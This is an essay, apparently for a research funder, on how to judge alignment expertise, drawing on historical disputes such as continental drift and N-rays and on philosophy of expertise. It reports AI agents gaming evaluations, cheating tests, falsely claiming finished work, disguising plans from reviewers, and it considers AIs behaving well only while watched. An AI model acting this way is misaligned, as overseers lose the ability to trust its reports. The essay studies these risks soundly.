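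Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent tested the same model again hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported. Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the agents' code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the true number could be higher.

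Both studies give the officer a better credential than a mathematical proof would, because the tasks are at least part of alignment research. Anthropic warns that the first study does not mean that current models are "general-purpose alignment scientists", because its researchers deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure. In both studies, people chose the problem and decided what would count as success. Wen and colleagues expect these decisions to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, and the officer's two applicants disagree about them.

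### From crisp tasks to fuzzy ones

Nobody seems to have measured how well skill at crisp alignment tasks carries over to fuzzy ones that are hard to supervise, and Bowkis and colleagues explain why measuring this would be difficult. They cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the suggestion that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will improve models at everything else. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues think direct feedback on writing explains this better than practice on checkable tasks does, because people can easily tell good writing from bad.

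Suppose a developer wants an AI that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, but people can't reliably judge such experiments. The developer could train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping the AI would learn what makes models honest. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict the results of bad tests. The developer could not easily discover this without a reliable way to judge the new experiments. If it had one, it could have used it to train the AI directly.

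The indirect evidence is mixed. Philosophers' ratings of AI answers have risen steeply with newer models, which suggests that some hard-to-check skills improve alongside those that can be checked. However, reviewers thought AI models' research proposals were almost as well presented as published papers but much less likely to succeed. Bowkis and colleagues report that when a programming task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. Both models are excellent at programming by any checkable standard, but that skill has not made them reliably honest about failure.

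Better evidence could come from tasks that specialists can judge but the AI's supervisors cannot, or from research problems that people solved after the AI's training data ends, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Researchers could then compare the AI's judgement with a known answer. The officer would learn how well skill carries over to tasks that somebody can judge, which is closer to what she wants to know than any test of mathematics.

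### Starting with the work that experiments can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith proposes a strategy that starts with empirical alignment research. He expects that people can safely automate this first, because experiments will expose many of the mistakes, as they do in biology or physics. People would then have the AI do a huge amount of empirical work on methods for judging research that experiments can't check. Once those methods were good enough, people could use them to automate conceptual research too.

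Some of the empirical work would improve people's ability to judge an AI's answers. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

Other experiments would test whether the AI itself can be trusted on harder questions. If people can judge physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. The result gives some evidence about how well a model trained on level 2 would do on level 3. In terms of the correlation model, Carlsmith wants to measure the correlation between neighbouring fields where answers can be checked, then extrapolate to fields where they can't.

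This looks more promising than trusting a record in mathematics, since each step is short and researchers can test most of them. But the last step goes beyond the evidence. An AI secretly working against its developers could behave well on every level they could check, and Carlsmith treats this as a separate problem that people would have to solve. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard an AI at the level of "top human experts" would have to meet. The interpretability researcher would probably welcome his plan. The theorist might object that it puts her school's work first and assumes we can learn how to judge his own work from experiments on today's models.

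John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that ordinary science already depends on conceptual work. He had found estimates of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release. He thinks the shorter figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells and assuming the cells were reabsorbing it, when most of it was drifting away. Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two results, and conclude that biology is messy. If noticing a wrong assumption is part of good empirical research, training an AI on experimental results may not produce a good empirical researcher either.

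Carlsmith replied that he defines conceptual research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein needed a great conceptual leap to arrive at relativity, but observations could test the theory. If an AI suggested that the 1-millisecond figure measured the wrong thing, biologists could probably test that too. Companies that want AI to do biology will also have to make it good at conceptual thinking.

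Wentworth answered that people can usually verify an AI's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but not its claim that nothing was overlooked. Carlsmith thought this was no harder than getting good suggestions from an AI in other fields, as long as the AI was not deliberately holding back. Wentworth roughly agreed with the comparison, but thought it left open which methods would make AIs good at conceptual work in any field.

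Carlsmith's idea of planting mistakes partly answers Wentworth. Researchers could remove an important consideration from each of a hundred papers and measure how often the AI detects the omission. If it detected 90% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 10% of complete papers, then a result of "nothing missing" would divide the odds of an omission by 9. But researchers can only remove considerations they already know about.

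## Disputed experts in young sciences

Historians know the outcome of many old scientific disputes, so the grant officer could ask which cues would have helped someone choose a side at the time. In two of the disputes below, geologists and doctors came to accept ideas that many of them had mocked. In two others, well-known physicists reported detections that turned out to be false. The phrenologists were wrong that the shape of the skull reveals character, but partly right that different parts of the brain have different functions.

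### A meteorologist moves the continents

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Geologists had already found matching fossils and rocks on continents separated by oceans. Some explained the matches by supposing that land between the continents had collapsed to form the sea floor. But gravity measurements suggested that continents float on denser material, so a continent could not sink that way. Wegener avoided this problem by arguing that the continents had moved sideways.

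Many geologists were scathing about Wegener's theory of continental drift. Discover's *Continental Drift* quotes the British geologist Philip Lake, who said that Wegener was "not seeking truth", and the president of the American Philosophical Society, who called the theory "utter, damned rot".

The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, calls it false that geologists rejected drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents. Popular accounts often give this explanation, and the physicist James Trefil lists the lack of a mechanism as one of the two main objections. Wegener's own suggestions, tidal pull and the Earth's rotation, were unconvincing, but geologists debated several others. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactive rocks drives slow currents beneath the continents that carry them along, which is close to the modern view. Many geologists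 thought he had found the cause, but most American geologists still rejected drift.

Oreskes attributes American geologists' hostility to continental drift partly to their standards for good science. They thought that a geologist should weigh several hypotheses against the evidence, and that Wegener had chosen his theory first and then looked for support. They also trusted a model of the Earth's crust that had predicted gravity across the United States very precisely. They rejected drift because it implied that the crust varied in thickness, which did not fit the model. The model's excellent predictions did not show that its assumptions were true.

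A funder in 1926 would have had several reasons to turn Wegener down. He was a meteorologist, and most American geologists disagreed with him. He also believed that measurements of longitude showed Greenland moving by metres or even tens of metres a year, whereas continents move by a few centimetres. He never became a professor in Germany, though the University of Graz in Austria appointed him in 1924. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* attributes his lack of a German chair to the ridicule his theory attracted. If so, the funder would have learned nothing from it beyond what she already knew about his colleagues' opinions.

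The best cue in Wegener's favour was that his few supporters had reached similar views by different routes. John Joly in Ireland started from radioactivity, Reginald Daly at Harvard from the Earth's layered structure, and Alexander du Toit in South Africa from a broad survey of the geological evidence. An outsider could also have noticed a weakness in how two of the Americans explained the fossils in 1933. They proposed that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and then sunk, but their only evidence for the bridges was the fossils the bridges were supposed to explain.

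Historians often say that a 1926 symposium in New York turned American geologists against continental drift. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this because Americans had already discussed the theory extensively, and it argues that the symposium papers did not justify rejecting every form of drift.

The evidence that settled the matter came from the sea floor. If new rock forms at ridges in the middle of the ocean and spreads outwards, and the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses, the sea floor should have parallel stripes of rock magnetised in opposite directions. Researchers in Britain and Canada independently proposed this, and by 1966 scientists had confirmed it, using data the US Navy had funded for military purposes. This was 54 years after Wegener's proposal and 36 years after his death.

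Historians disagree about whether geologists had to take so long to accept continental drift. Oreskes thinks the evidence and a good explanation were available decades earlier, but that American geologists' prior commitments kept them from accepting the theory. Pellegrini (2019) cites others who think geologists lacked the technology to test it. A better judge could have backed Wegener in the 1930s if Oreskes is right, but on the other view even an ideal judge would have had to wait until the theory could be tested.

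### Bacteria in the stomach

In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's stomach. Most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive there for long. Barry Marshall, a doctor in training, joined him in 1981. They studied 100 patients and found the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had ulcers in the duodenum, just below the stomach. Marshall submitted a report to a meeting of Australian gastroenterologists, arguing that the bacteria might cause ulcers. It was one of eight rejected out of 67 submissions.

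According to the philosopher Paul Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, Marshall then swallowed the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, which cleared up on its own. Marshall (2014), in *Helicobacter pylori*, likewise describes a sudden illness with vomiting and bad breath. In the popular version, which Kao (2000) repeats, he gave himself ulcers and cured them with antibiotics. The experiment showed that the bacteria could inflame a healthy stomach, but not that they caused ulcers.

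Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed papers from the decade before the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer's large 1950s study and found that researchers had already abandoned an earlier version of the bacterial theory. Another common story is that Palmer's study ended the theory, and philosophers have used this as an example of scientists sharing a misleading result too widely.

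The sceptics of the 1980s had good reasons. On the medical website Science-Based Medicine, Kimball Atwood points out that drugs that reduced stomach acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking them. An outsider could have understood both facts and might have concluded that acid was only part of the explanation.

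Marshall's manner did not help him. Walter Peterson, a gastroenterologist who doubted the theory, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia". Martin Blaser, an infectious disease expert, thought Marshall was a madman after hearing him speak in 1983, but later became a leading researcher on the bacteria.

Microbiologists were more receptive to the bacterial theory of ulcers than gastroenterologists were, because they had no established theory to defend and could grow the bacteria themselves. Their reaction would have been a useful cue for an outsider, since people in a neighbouring field could check part of the claim without first accepting the rest. Financial interests would have been a less useful cue. The makers of acid-reducing drugs stood to lose a lot of money, but they did not campaign against the theory.

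Clinical trials largely settled the dispute. In one that began in 1985, Marshall, Warren and their colleagues randomly assigned 100 patients to different combinations of drugs. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those who did not. Critics suggested that bismuth, one of the drugs in such trials, might have healed the ulcers by some means other than killing the bacteria. Austrian researchers then ran a trial without bismuth, and antibiotics still worked. In 1994, 12 years after the 1982 study of 100 patients, a panel of experts who had not taken sides, convened by the US National Institutes of Health, recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. Some doctors still disagreed, partly because nobody had produced an ulcer by infecting a healthy person or animal.

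### Rays that only some people could see

René Blondlot, an eminent physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation in 1903 and named it N-rays after the city. Physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity only a few years earlier, so the claim was not outlandish. To detect N-rays, an observer in a dark room watched a small spark or a patch of luminous paint and judged whether it brightened.

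Other researchers soon reported seeing the effect. Terence Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, counts at least 30 papers confirming the rays within a year, and MIT Libraries (2011) reports nearly 300 articles about them by 1906. The supporters included Jean Becquerel, whose father had discovered radioactivity.

In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that was essential to the experiment. In the usual account, Blondlot went on seeing N-rays. Wood's letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints, describes this test and several others that the usual account leaves out. Wood asked the experimenters to say when he was blocking the rays with his hand, and they never got it right. He also secretly replaced a steel file, supposedly a source of N-rays, with a piece of wood, and Blondlot's colleague still saw the effect.

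Wood also turned the prism to the left or right in the dark and asked which way it was pointing. The experimenter and his assistant were wrong in all three trials. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight. If the rays were real and let an observer answer correctly 90% of the time, this would happen only one time in a thousand. The result was therefore 125 times as likely if they were guessing, and the three trials took only a few minutes.

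Before Wood's visit, many skilled physicists had already tried and failed to see the rays, including Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany, and these failures were why he went. Most of the successful observers were in France. An outsider who only counted confirmations would have missed this reason for suspicion and believed in N-rays.

When Wood could not see a change in the spark, Blondlot's supporters told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. Some skills do take practice, and psychoanalysts make a similar argument for their own training. But an observer who can see something that others can't should be able to show this in a blind trial. Wood proposed one, and suggested that physicists who saw N-rays and physicists who did not should run experiments together.

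After Wood's letter, the French Academy of Sciences received only one more report confirming the rays, according to the historian Mary Jo Nye, whom Hines cites. The dispute had lasted about a year and a half. Blondlot was never persuaded, and in 1906 he declined a French journal's proposal to test whether he could tell which of two sealed boxes contained a source of N-rays. He was still respected after the rays were discredited, and the Academy gave him a valuable prize at the end of 1904, mainly for his earlier work.

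### Gravitational waves that nobody else could find

Joseph Weber was a respected physicist at the University of Maryland who had helped to develop the ideas behind the laser. In 1969 he announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders, which should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Cylinders in Maryland and near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres apart, had vibrated at the same moment more often than he would have expected by chance.

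His method was easy to understand. Random noise sometimes disturbs two detectors at once by chance. To estimate how often, researchers can shift one detector's record by a few seconds and count the coincidences that remain. If the unshifted records have clearly more coincidences, a common cause may have affected both detectors.

But Weber's signals were suspiciously strong. Astronomers calculated that if the waves came from the centre of the galaxy, as he believed, the galaxy had to be turning an implausible amount of matter into gravitational waves every year. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Critics found that a programming mistake had created many of the coincidences in one set of data. Weber also reported coincidences with a detector in Rochester, New York, before learning that the two laboratories had used different time zones. The records were about four hours apart,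 so no wave could have caused the matches.

Collins began interviewing the physicists in 1972, when the controversy was at its peak, and later used it to illustrate what he called the experimenter's regress. To know whether a detector works, physicists want to see whether it detects gravitational waves. But if they disagree about whether there are any waves strong enough to detect, they can't use the results to decide which detectors are good. Weber could always point to some difference between his equipment and a critic's.

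The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists had other ways to check their detectors. For example, they could apply a small electrical force to a cylinder and see whether the equipment registered it. Weber objected that real waves might not resemble these artificial pulses. Franklin seems right that the critics' case was strong as a whole, since the failed searches, the calibrations and Weber's mistakes all counted against Weber's claim. But Collins's argument explains why no single experiment forced Weber to give up.

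By 1975, about six years after Joseph Weber first claimed to have detected gravitational waves, almost every physicist in the field had rejected his claims. He defended them until he died in 2000, and other physicists ignored a paper he published in 1996. In 2015 LIGO detected gravitational waves with lasers and mirrors. The first signal stretched and squeezed space by about one part in 10<sup>21</sup>, a change at least ten thousand times too small for Weber's early cylinders to detect.

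Still, many physicists credit Weber with founding their field, because few people had thought gravitational waves worth looking for before he built his detectors. A funder would have been right to support him in 1960 but wrong to trust his results in 1972.

### Bumps on the skull

In the 1790s the Viennese doctor Franz Joseph Gall began to teach that the brain consists of separate organs, each responsible for a trait or ability. He listed 27 organs, including ones for pride and musical talent. He also thought that a well-developed organ pushed out the skull above it, so that a trained observer could read someone's character from the shape of their head.

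Phrenology, as his followers called it, soon had many of the outward signs of a science. Enthusiasts founded a society in Edinburgh in 1820 and a journal in 1823, and similar groups appeared in many other towns. Their members gave lectures, collected skulls and published case histories. But the societies mostly consisted of people who already accepted the theory, so outsiders could learn little about whether a phrenologist was right from his standing among other phrenologists.

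Gall's credentials were misleading in a different way. He was an excellent anatomist, and even opponents admired his dissections. His skill gave an outsider reason to trust him on the structure of the brain, but little reason to trust him about skulls. She could have found the weakness in the argument about skulls herself. If a cruel man had no bump for cruelty, a phrenologist could say that some other organ was compensating for it, and with 27 organs to choose from, he could explain almost any head.

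Phrenology's scientific opponents did not have the right theory either. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of birds and other animals and wrongly concluded that thought and perception did not depend on separate regions of the upper brain. Many scientists thought this refuted Gall.

One of Gall's followers, the doctor Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, collected cases of patients who had lost their speech after injuries to the front of the brain. In 1848 he offered 500 francs to anyone who could show him a patient with severe damage there and normal speech. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had been able to say little except "tan", and found damage to the left frontal lobe. Gall had placed memory for words in roughly the right part of the brain, behind the eyes, but partly for the bad reason that he had noticed bulging eyes in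 schoolmates with good verbal memories. In 1870 two German researchers strengthened the case for localised function by showing that applying electricity to particular parts of a dog's brain made particular muscles move.

Scientists had mostly lost interest in reading skulls by the middle of the nineteenth century, though no single test had discredited the practice. Customers continued to pay for readings, and a British phrenological society survived until 1967. In 2018 researchers at Oxford compared brain scans of thousands of people with information about their lives and found no support for Gall's claims about the shape of the head.

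### Which cues pointed the right way

The table shows which answer each cue would have suggested to an informed outsider at the height of the dispute. "Right" means the answer that scientists later accepted. For phrenology, the table separates claims about skulls from claims about brains where the distinction affects the result.

| | Wegener | Marshall and Warren | Blondlot | Weber | Phrenology |
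|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Mixed | Mixed | Right | Right | Right on skulls |
| Endorsements | Wrong in America, mixed in Europe | Wrong from gastroenterologists, better from microbiologists | Wrong in France, right abroad | Mixed, then right | Mixed |
| Credentials | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong on skulls, right on brains |
| Interests | No help | No help | Right (local and national pride) | No help | Right on skulls (paid readings) |
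| Predictions and tests | Wrong (Greenland) | Right, once trials began | Right | Right | Right on speech |
| Success in other fields | Slightly right | No help | Wrong | Wrong | Right on brains only |
| What settled it | Magnetic stripes | Trials of antibiotics | Blind trials, failed replications | Other detectors, errors in the analysis | Brain injuries, electrical stimulation |
| Time taken | 54 years | 12 years | 1.5 years | 6 years | Over 60 years for speech |

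Predictions and tests were the best guide, giving the right answer in four of the five cases. This is partly circular, because they also ended most of the disputes. A funder in 1984 could not have used the results of a trial that began in 1985.

Endorsements were more useful to outsiders who considered who was endorsing whom. Support for N-rays came mostly from one country, while Wegener's supporters had little in common. Microbiologists judged Marshall and Warren's claim that bacteria cause ulcers more accurately than ulcer specialists did.

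### Why five famous cases prove little

Five cases are too few to rank the cues. A cue no better than a coin flip would be right in at least four of five cases about 19% of the time. With six such cues, all independent, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 71%.

The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember disputes that ended dramatically. Credentials look like a very poor guide in the table, but popular histories leave out routine successes, such as a qualified geologist correctly identifying an ordinary rock. In everyday science, qualified people are right far more often than unqualified ones, and disputes like these are famous partly because they were exceptions.

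Suppose 1,000 people challenge the accepted view in their fields, and only ten of them are right. If historians write about eight of the ten who were right and ten of the 990 who were wrong, then 44% of the challengers they write about were right, compared with 1% of all challengers. Someone who had read only the histories would greatly overestimate the chance that the next person to compare himself to Wegener is right.

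The case of John Lykoudis, a Greek family doctor, shows how hard it is to correct for this. He began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, more than twenty years before Marshall and Warren's study. He said he had treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper, and the Athens Medical Association fined him. In 1967 he proposed a fair test, in which a hospital would give 50 patients his treatment and 50 the usual one, but the authorities refused. He died in 1980, before anyone knew that he was probably right.

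Atwood compares Lykoudis with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with diets and enzymes. Like Lykoudis, Gonzalez relied on patients' testimonials, said his treatment was not toxic, came into conflict with regulators and asked for a proper trial. He eventually got one for pancreatic cancer, and the patients who chose his treatment died much sooner on average than those who chose chemotherapy. Before anyone tested the two men's treatments, an outsider who knew only these similarities could not have told which man was right.

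Other people could not check Lykoudis's theory because he never identified the bacteria, whereas Warren could show them to anyone with a microscope. A funder could have noticed this difference at the time, but she could have concluded from it only that Lykoudis had not proved his case. Although his testimonials did not justify believing in the treatment, his proposal for a trial was a good reason to test it.

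Knowing how a dispute ended also distorts how people see the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had turned out. Those who were told judged the reported outcome more likely than the others did, even when asked to ignore what they had been told. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it probably affects the table too. Wegener's supporters were isolated from each other, which now looks like a sign of independence, but if continental drift had been wrong, the same historian might describe them as scattered eccentrics.

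A fairer study would use disputes whose outcomes the judges didn't know. Researchers could choose contested claims at random from the journals of, say, 1950, remove the names and anything published later, and ask people to score the cues. They would look up what happened only after the scoring. They would probably find many claims that no one ever tested, which are missing from a list of five settled cases and might be the best comparison for alignment.

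### Whether alignment will get its test in time

Evidence that most researchers on both sides could accept eventually decided all five disputes, though Blondlot and Weber never accepted it. Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field can expect similar evidence before people build AI systems that are too powerful to control.

There is some reason for optimism about alignment research, because much of it can be repeated easily. Disputes ended fastest where this was true, as with N-rays. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and test whether others can find it without being told what it is, which is close to the blind trial that Wood proposed. AI systems also improve in steps, so researchers can check the predictions they made from one model against the next.

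Geologists also settled a question about an event nobody could observe, the separation of Africa from South America, because the theory had a consequence they could look for on the sea floor. The officer's two applicants might likewise find something that should be present in today's models if one of them is right about superintelligence, but not if the other is. They can do this without accepting each other's theories, as long as they agree on what the theories imply.

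But the comparison with geology is also discouraging. Geologists could study the record of the past in the sea floor, while alignment researchers need to know about systems that do not exist. Unlike rocks, a capable AI might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together worried specialists and sceptics, they found no near-term event that was likely to settle their dispute.

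Lack of time may be the greater problem. The dispute over ulcers took 12 years to settle and the one over continental drift took 54, but the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. AI could speed up alignment research, but also the development of more dangerous systems. Geologists lost little by being wrong about the continents for half a century, but a mistake that long in alignment research could do serious harm.

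The optimistic answer is more plausible for narrow questions, such as whether a tool can find a hidden fault in a current model, but the pessimistic answer is more plausible for the question that divides the officer's applicants. Oreskes's account of continental drift gives the officer another reason for caution. Evidence may not be enough if researchers reject it because of their standards for good science, and geologists had forty years to loosen theirs.

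## Whether an AI can be credited as an alignment expert

Suppose an AI company tells the grant officer that its newest model is an alignment expert and asks her to fund a project in which the model does most of the research. She could doubt this claim for two reasons. Expertise may require beliefs or understanding that AI systems lack, in which case no AI can be an expert. Or perhaps an AI can be an expert, but nobody can establish that this one is, because alignment researchers disagree about what good alignment research looks like.

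### Whether an AI fits the definitions

Goldman's definition requires an expert to have many true beliefs, and it is unclear whether AI systems have beliefs. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, grants that current systems may not meet definitions of this kind, but thinks this counts against the definitions, because people already seem to rely on AI systems as authorities. This argument is a little hasty, since people also rely on clocks and calculators without regarding them as authorities. The officer can avoid the question of belief by counting correct answers instead.

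Goldman's early definition of an expert allowed someone to qualify by having fewer false beliefs than most people. Croce objects in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* that a herbalist who suspends judgement on an experimental cancer treatment has no false beliefs about it, while the oncologists testing it probably have several. An AI that declines to answer whenever it is unsure would resemble the herbalist. Its low error rate would be welcome, but would not make it an alignment expert.

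Goldman and Coady also disagree about whether an expert must know a lot or only more than other people. Croce imagines Emma, who belongs to a closed community led by a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. Coady's definition makes her the community's medical expert, but Goldman's does not. If nobody knows much about aligning superintelligence, an AI that knew significantly more than everyone else would be an expert under Coady's definition but perhaps not under Goldman's.

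Goldman later defined experts by their ability to help other people solve problems they could not solve alone. Many AI systems can do this. Croce rejects the definition because real experts can be hopeless teachers, and people who know very little can still pass on a few truths. He defines an expert as someone able to contribute to a field's progress by offering true answers to its disputed questions. This definition fits how researchers usually talk about each other, but it does not help the officer, because her applicants disagree about what progress is.

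Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems lack something more basic, the understanding that expertise requires. On their account, a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and the hybrid can be an expert. The officer would then credit the team rather than the model. Ferrario and colleagues were responding to claims about systems that make accurate predictions, and their view is harder to apply to agents that propose ideas and run experiments for days with little human help. If the people on a team understand less of the research than the model can explain, it is odd to say that they supply all the understanding.

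On a purely social definition, an expert is whoever a community treats as one, so an AI could easily qualify. *Expertise and Society* objects that rival groups can then create their own experts without meeting any objective criteria. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also rejects the view that someone has an expert's authority only if the public regards them as an expert. On the social definition, a company could make its model an expert by advertising it well enough.

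Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that much of this debate misses the point. People who compare AI systems to experts need not claim that the systems are experts, only that they can be sources of authority and trust. Authority in this sense is a relationship. Lange adopts a definition under which a system is an authority for the officer if she correctly believes that it is much better placed than she is to answer some kind of question, and that it is able and ready to help her. It could be an authority for her without being one for either applicant.

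She would still have to decide how far to defer to it. Some philosophers hold that an authority's opinion should replace your own reasons, because a reliable authority will be right more often than you are. Lange thinks an AI's opinion should be added to your reasons, partly because users tend to assume, sometimes wrongly, that the AI has already considered everything they know. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, the officer is right about 60%, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is 86% (odds of 9 × 4/6, or 6 to 1). If they agree, it is 93%. She would therefore accept the AI's answer in both cases, but with more confidence when it matches her own.

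Lange also lists four reasons not to defer to an AI system. The question may lie outside the area in which people have validated the system, the system may have shown bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority may disagree, or the user may know something the system probably did not consider. The first reason always applies to the question that divides the officer's applicants, because nobody has validated any system's judgement about superintelligence. The third will usually apply too. By Lange's rule, she could defer to an AI about statistics or code but not about which applicant is making progress.

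### Three schools rate one AI

Even if an AI can be an expert in principle, the officer still has to choose whose standards it must meet. Suppose she asks three schools of researchers to mark anonymous samples of alignment research. The schools are interpretability researchers, theorists, and supervision researchers, who work on methods such as debate. Each school marks out of 100 and would expect one of its own experts to score 70. She submits work by two AI systems, Alder and Birch, and by her two human applicants.

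She could then use any of three rules. The first credits a candidate as an expert relative to each school that gives a mark of at least 70. The second credits a candidate only if they meet every reasonable standard, which here means the standards of all three schools. The third is a weighted vote, in which a candidate needs the support of schools with more than half the total weight. She gives the interpretability school 45% of the weight, the supervision school 30% and the theorists 25%, in proportion to their numbers.

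| Candidate | Interpretability | Supervision | Theory | Relative to a school | Every school | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 85 | 75 | 30 | Expert for two | No | Yes (75%) |
| Birch | 71 | 72 | 70 | Expert for all | Yes | Yes (100%) |
| Interpretability researcher | 92 | 65 | 25 | Expert for one | No | No (45%) |
| Theorist | 20 | 55 | 95 | Expert for one | No | No (25%) |

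Relative credit is the easiest to defend, because even the theorists can agree that interpretability researchers regard Alder as an expert. But the officer already knew that the schools had different standards, and this rule gives her no way to choose between them.

Requiring every school's approval would rule out both human applicants, so if the officer turns Alder down for this reason, she ought to turn them down too. Only Birch passes, and no school considers it outstanding. Birch may be a sound generalist, or it may have learned to write papers that nobody objects to. Unanimous approval also would not expose a mistake that all three schools share, such as physicists' former belief in the aether.

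The weighted vote nearly always produces a decision, but the decision can depend on details unrelated to the candidate. If the officer averaged the marks instead of counting votes, Alder would score 68.25 and fail. If the officer then moved five points of weight from the theorists to the interpretability researchers, Alder's average would rise to 71 and it would pass.

A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the marks would therefore have a lot of freedom. Alder's developer could choose the weighted vote. It could keep the unanimity rule but argue that the theorists' standard is unreasonable, which would leave two schools, both in favour. It could use relative credit and advertise that "alignment researchers" rate its model as an expert, without naming the school. It could also employ enough researchers to form its own school. A competitor could do the opposite and find a new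 school to veto Alder. If a system had an 80% chance of satisfying each school, independently of the others, it would satisfy every school about half the time if there were three, but only 11% of the time if there were ten.

A company whose model counts as an alignment expert gains prestige and can also cite the model's approval when it wants to release its next system. The officer should therefore choose the schools, the weights and the rule before anyone marks the work, use the same ones for people, and publish each school's marks separately.

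Which rule she should fix depends on what the credit will allow the AI to do. Relative credit is enough for an AI that suggests experiments, since a bad suggestion wastes some time and money. A stricter rule makes sense before an AI's opinion can clear a dangerous system for release. The objection is that a theorist who thinks all current methods are hopeless would veto every system for ever. If he is wrong, that would be very costly, but if he is right, his veto is the most useful thing the rule could produce. (The schools would first have to accept the rule, which is the public license problem again.)

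Carlsmith sees some hope for narrower agreement, because analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which arguments are novel or which objections are forceful, even when they disagree about the answers. Alignment schools might likewise agree that an AI argues well. This would credit the AI's skill at argument, and the officer should not let a developer present it as credit for being right.

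### Finding someone better than yourself

All three rules rely on researchers' marks, and a researcher may simply give high marks to work she agrees with. Nguyen calls the resulting difficulty the agreement problem. If I rate people by how often they agree with me, I can never find anyone better than I am, because I mark advisers down for disagreeing and those who share my view add nothing to it.

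Suppose a reviewer answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. An AI answers 90% correctly, and its mistakes are independent of hers, so the two agree 66% of the time. Her former student also answers 70% correctly but has picked up most of her mistakes, and agrees with her on 90% of questions. If she judges them by how often they agree with her, she will rank the student well above the AI.

Nguyen answers that she can also consider how they came to agree, and he gives three examples. In the first, an academic adviser keeps producing new arguments against a person's considered views, and the person usually ends up accepting them. The adviser is probably the greater expert because he or she keeps producing the better arguments. The officer could test an AI in the same way. Researchers would write down their views, read the AI's arguments, and report some months later which arguments they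 still accepted.

An AI trained to win approval could pass this test without being right. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems changed people's minds partly by making many claims, and people hardly noticed which ones were false. To check for this, the officer could have the AI argue for positions it rejects as well as those it endorses. If researchers accepted 60% of its arguments for its own positions and 55% of its arguments for the opposite ones, their acceptance would mostly reflect its skill at persuasion. Acceptance rates of 60% and 15% would be more reassuring. But training for approval may also have taught the AI to endorse whatever is easiest to defend to reviewers, in which case the gap would be large even if its positions were false.

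Nguyen's next example is a friend who explains a person's moral intuitions better than the person can. An AI could similarly tell a researcher what lies behind her judgements of other people's work. To test this, the researcher could take 40 research proposals she has already judged and show the AI her verdicts on 20. The AI would write down the standard she seems to apply and use it to predict her verdicts on the other 20. This would be a better test than how convincing the explanation sounds. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns that a system may produce compelling explanations without real competence, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) connects displays of an AI's reasoning with people's tendency to see the AI as superior and defer to it.

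This makes the explanation testable, but a model rewarded whenever reviewers like its work will learn what reviewers like, which is close to what the test measures. If it predicted all 20 verdicts correctly, it would have shown that it understands the researcher's judgement, including any mistakes. Of the three tests, this one gives the officer the least reason to think the AI knows more about alignment than the researcher does.

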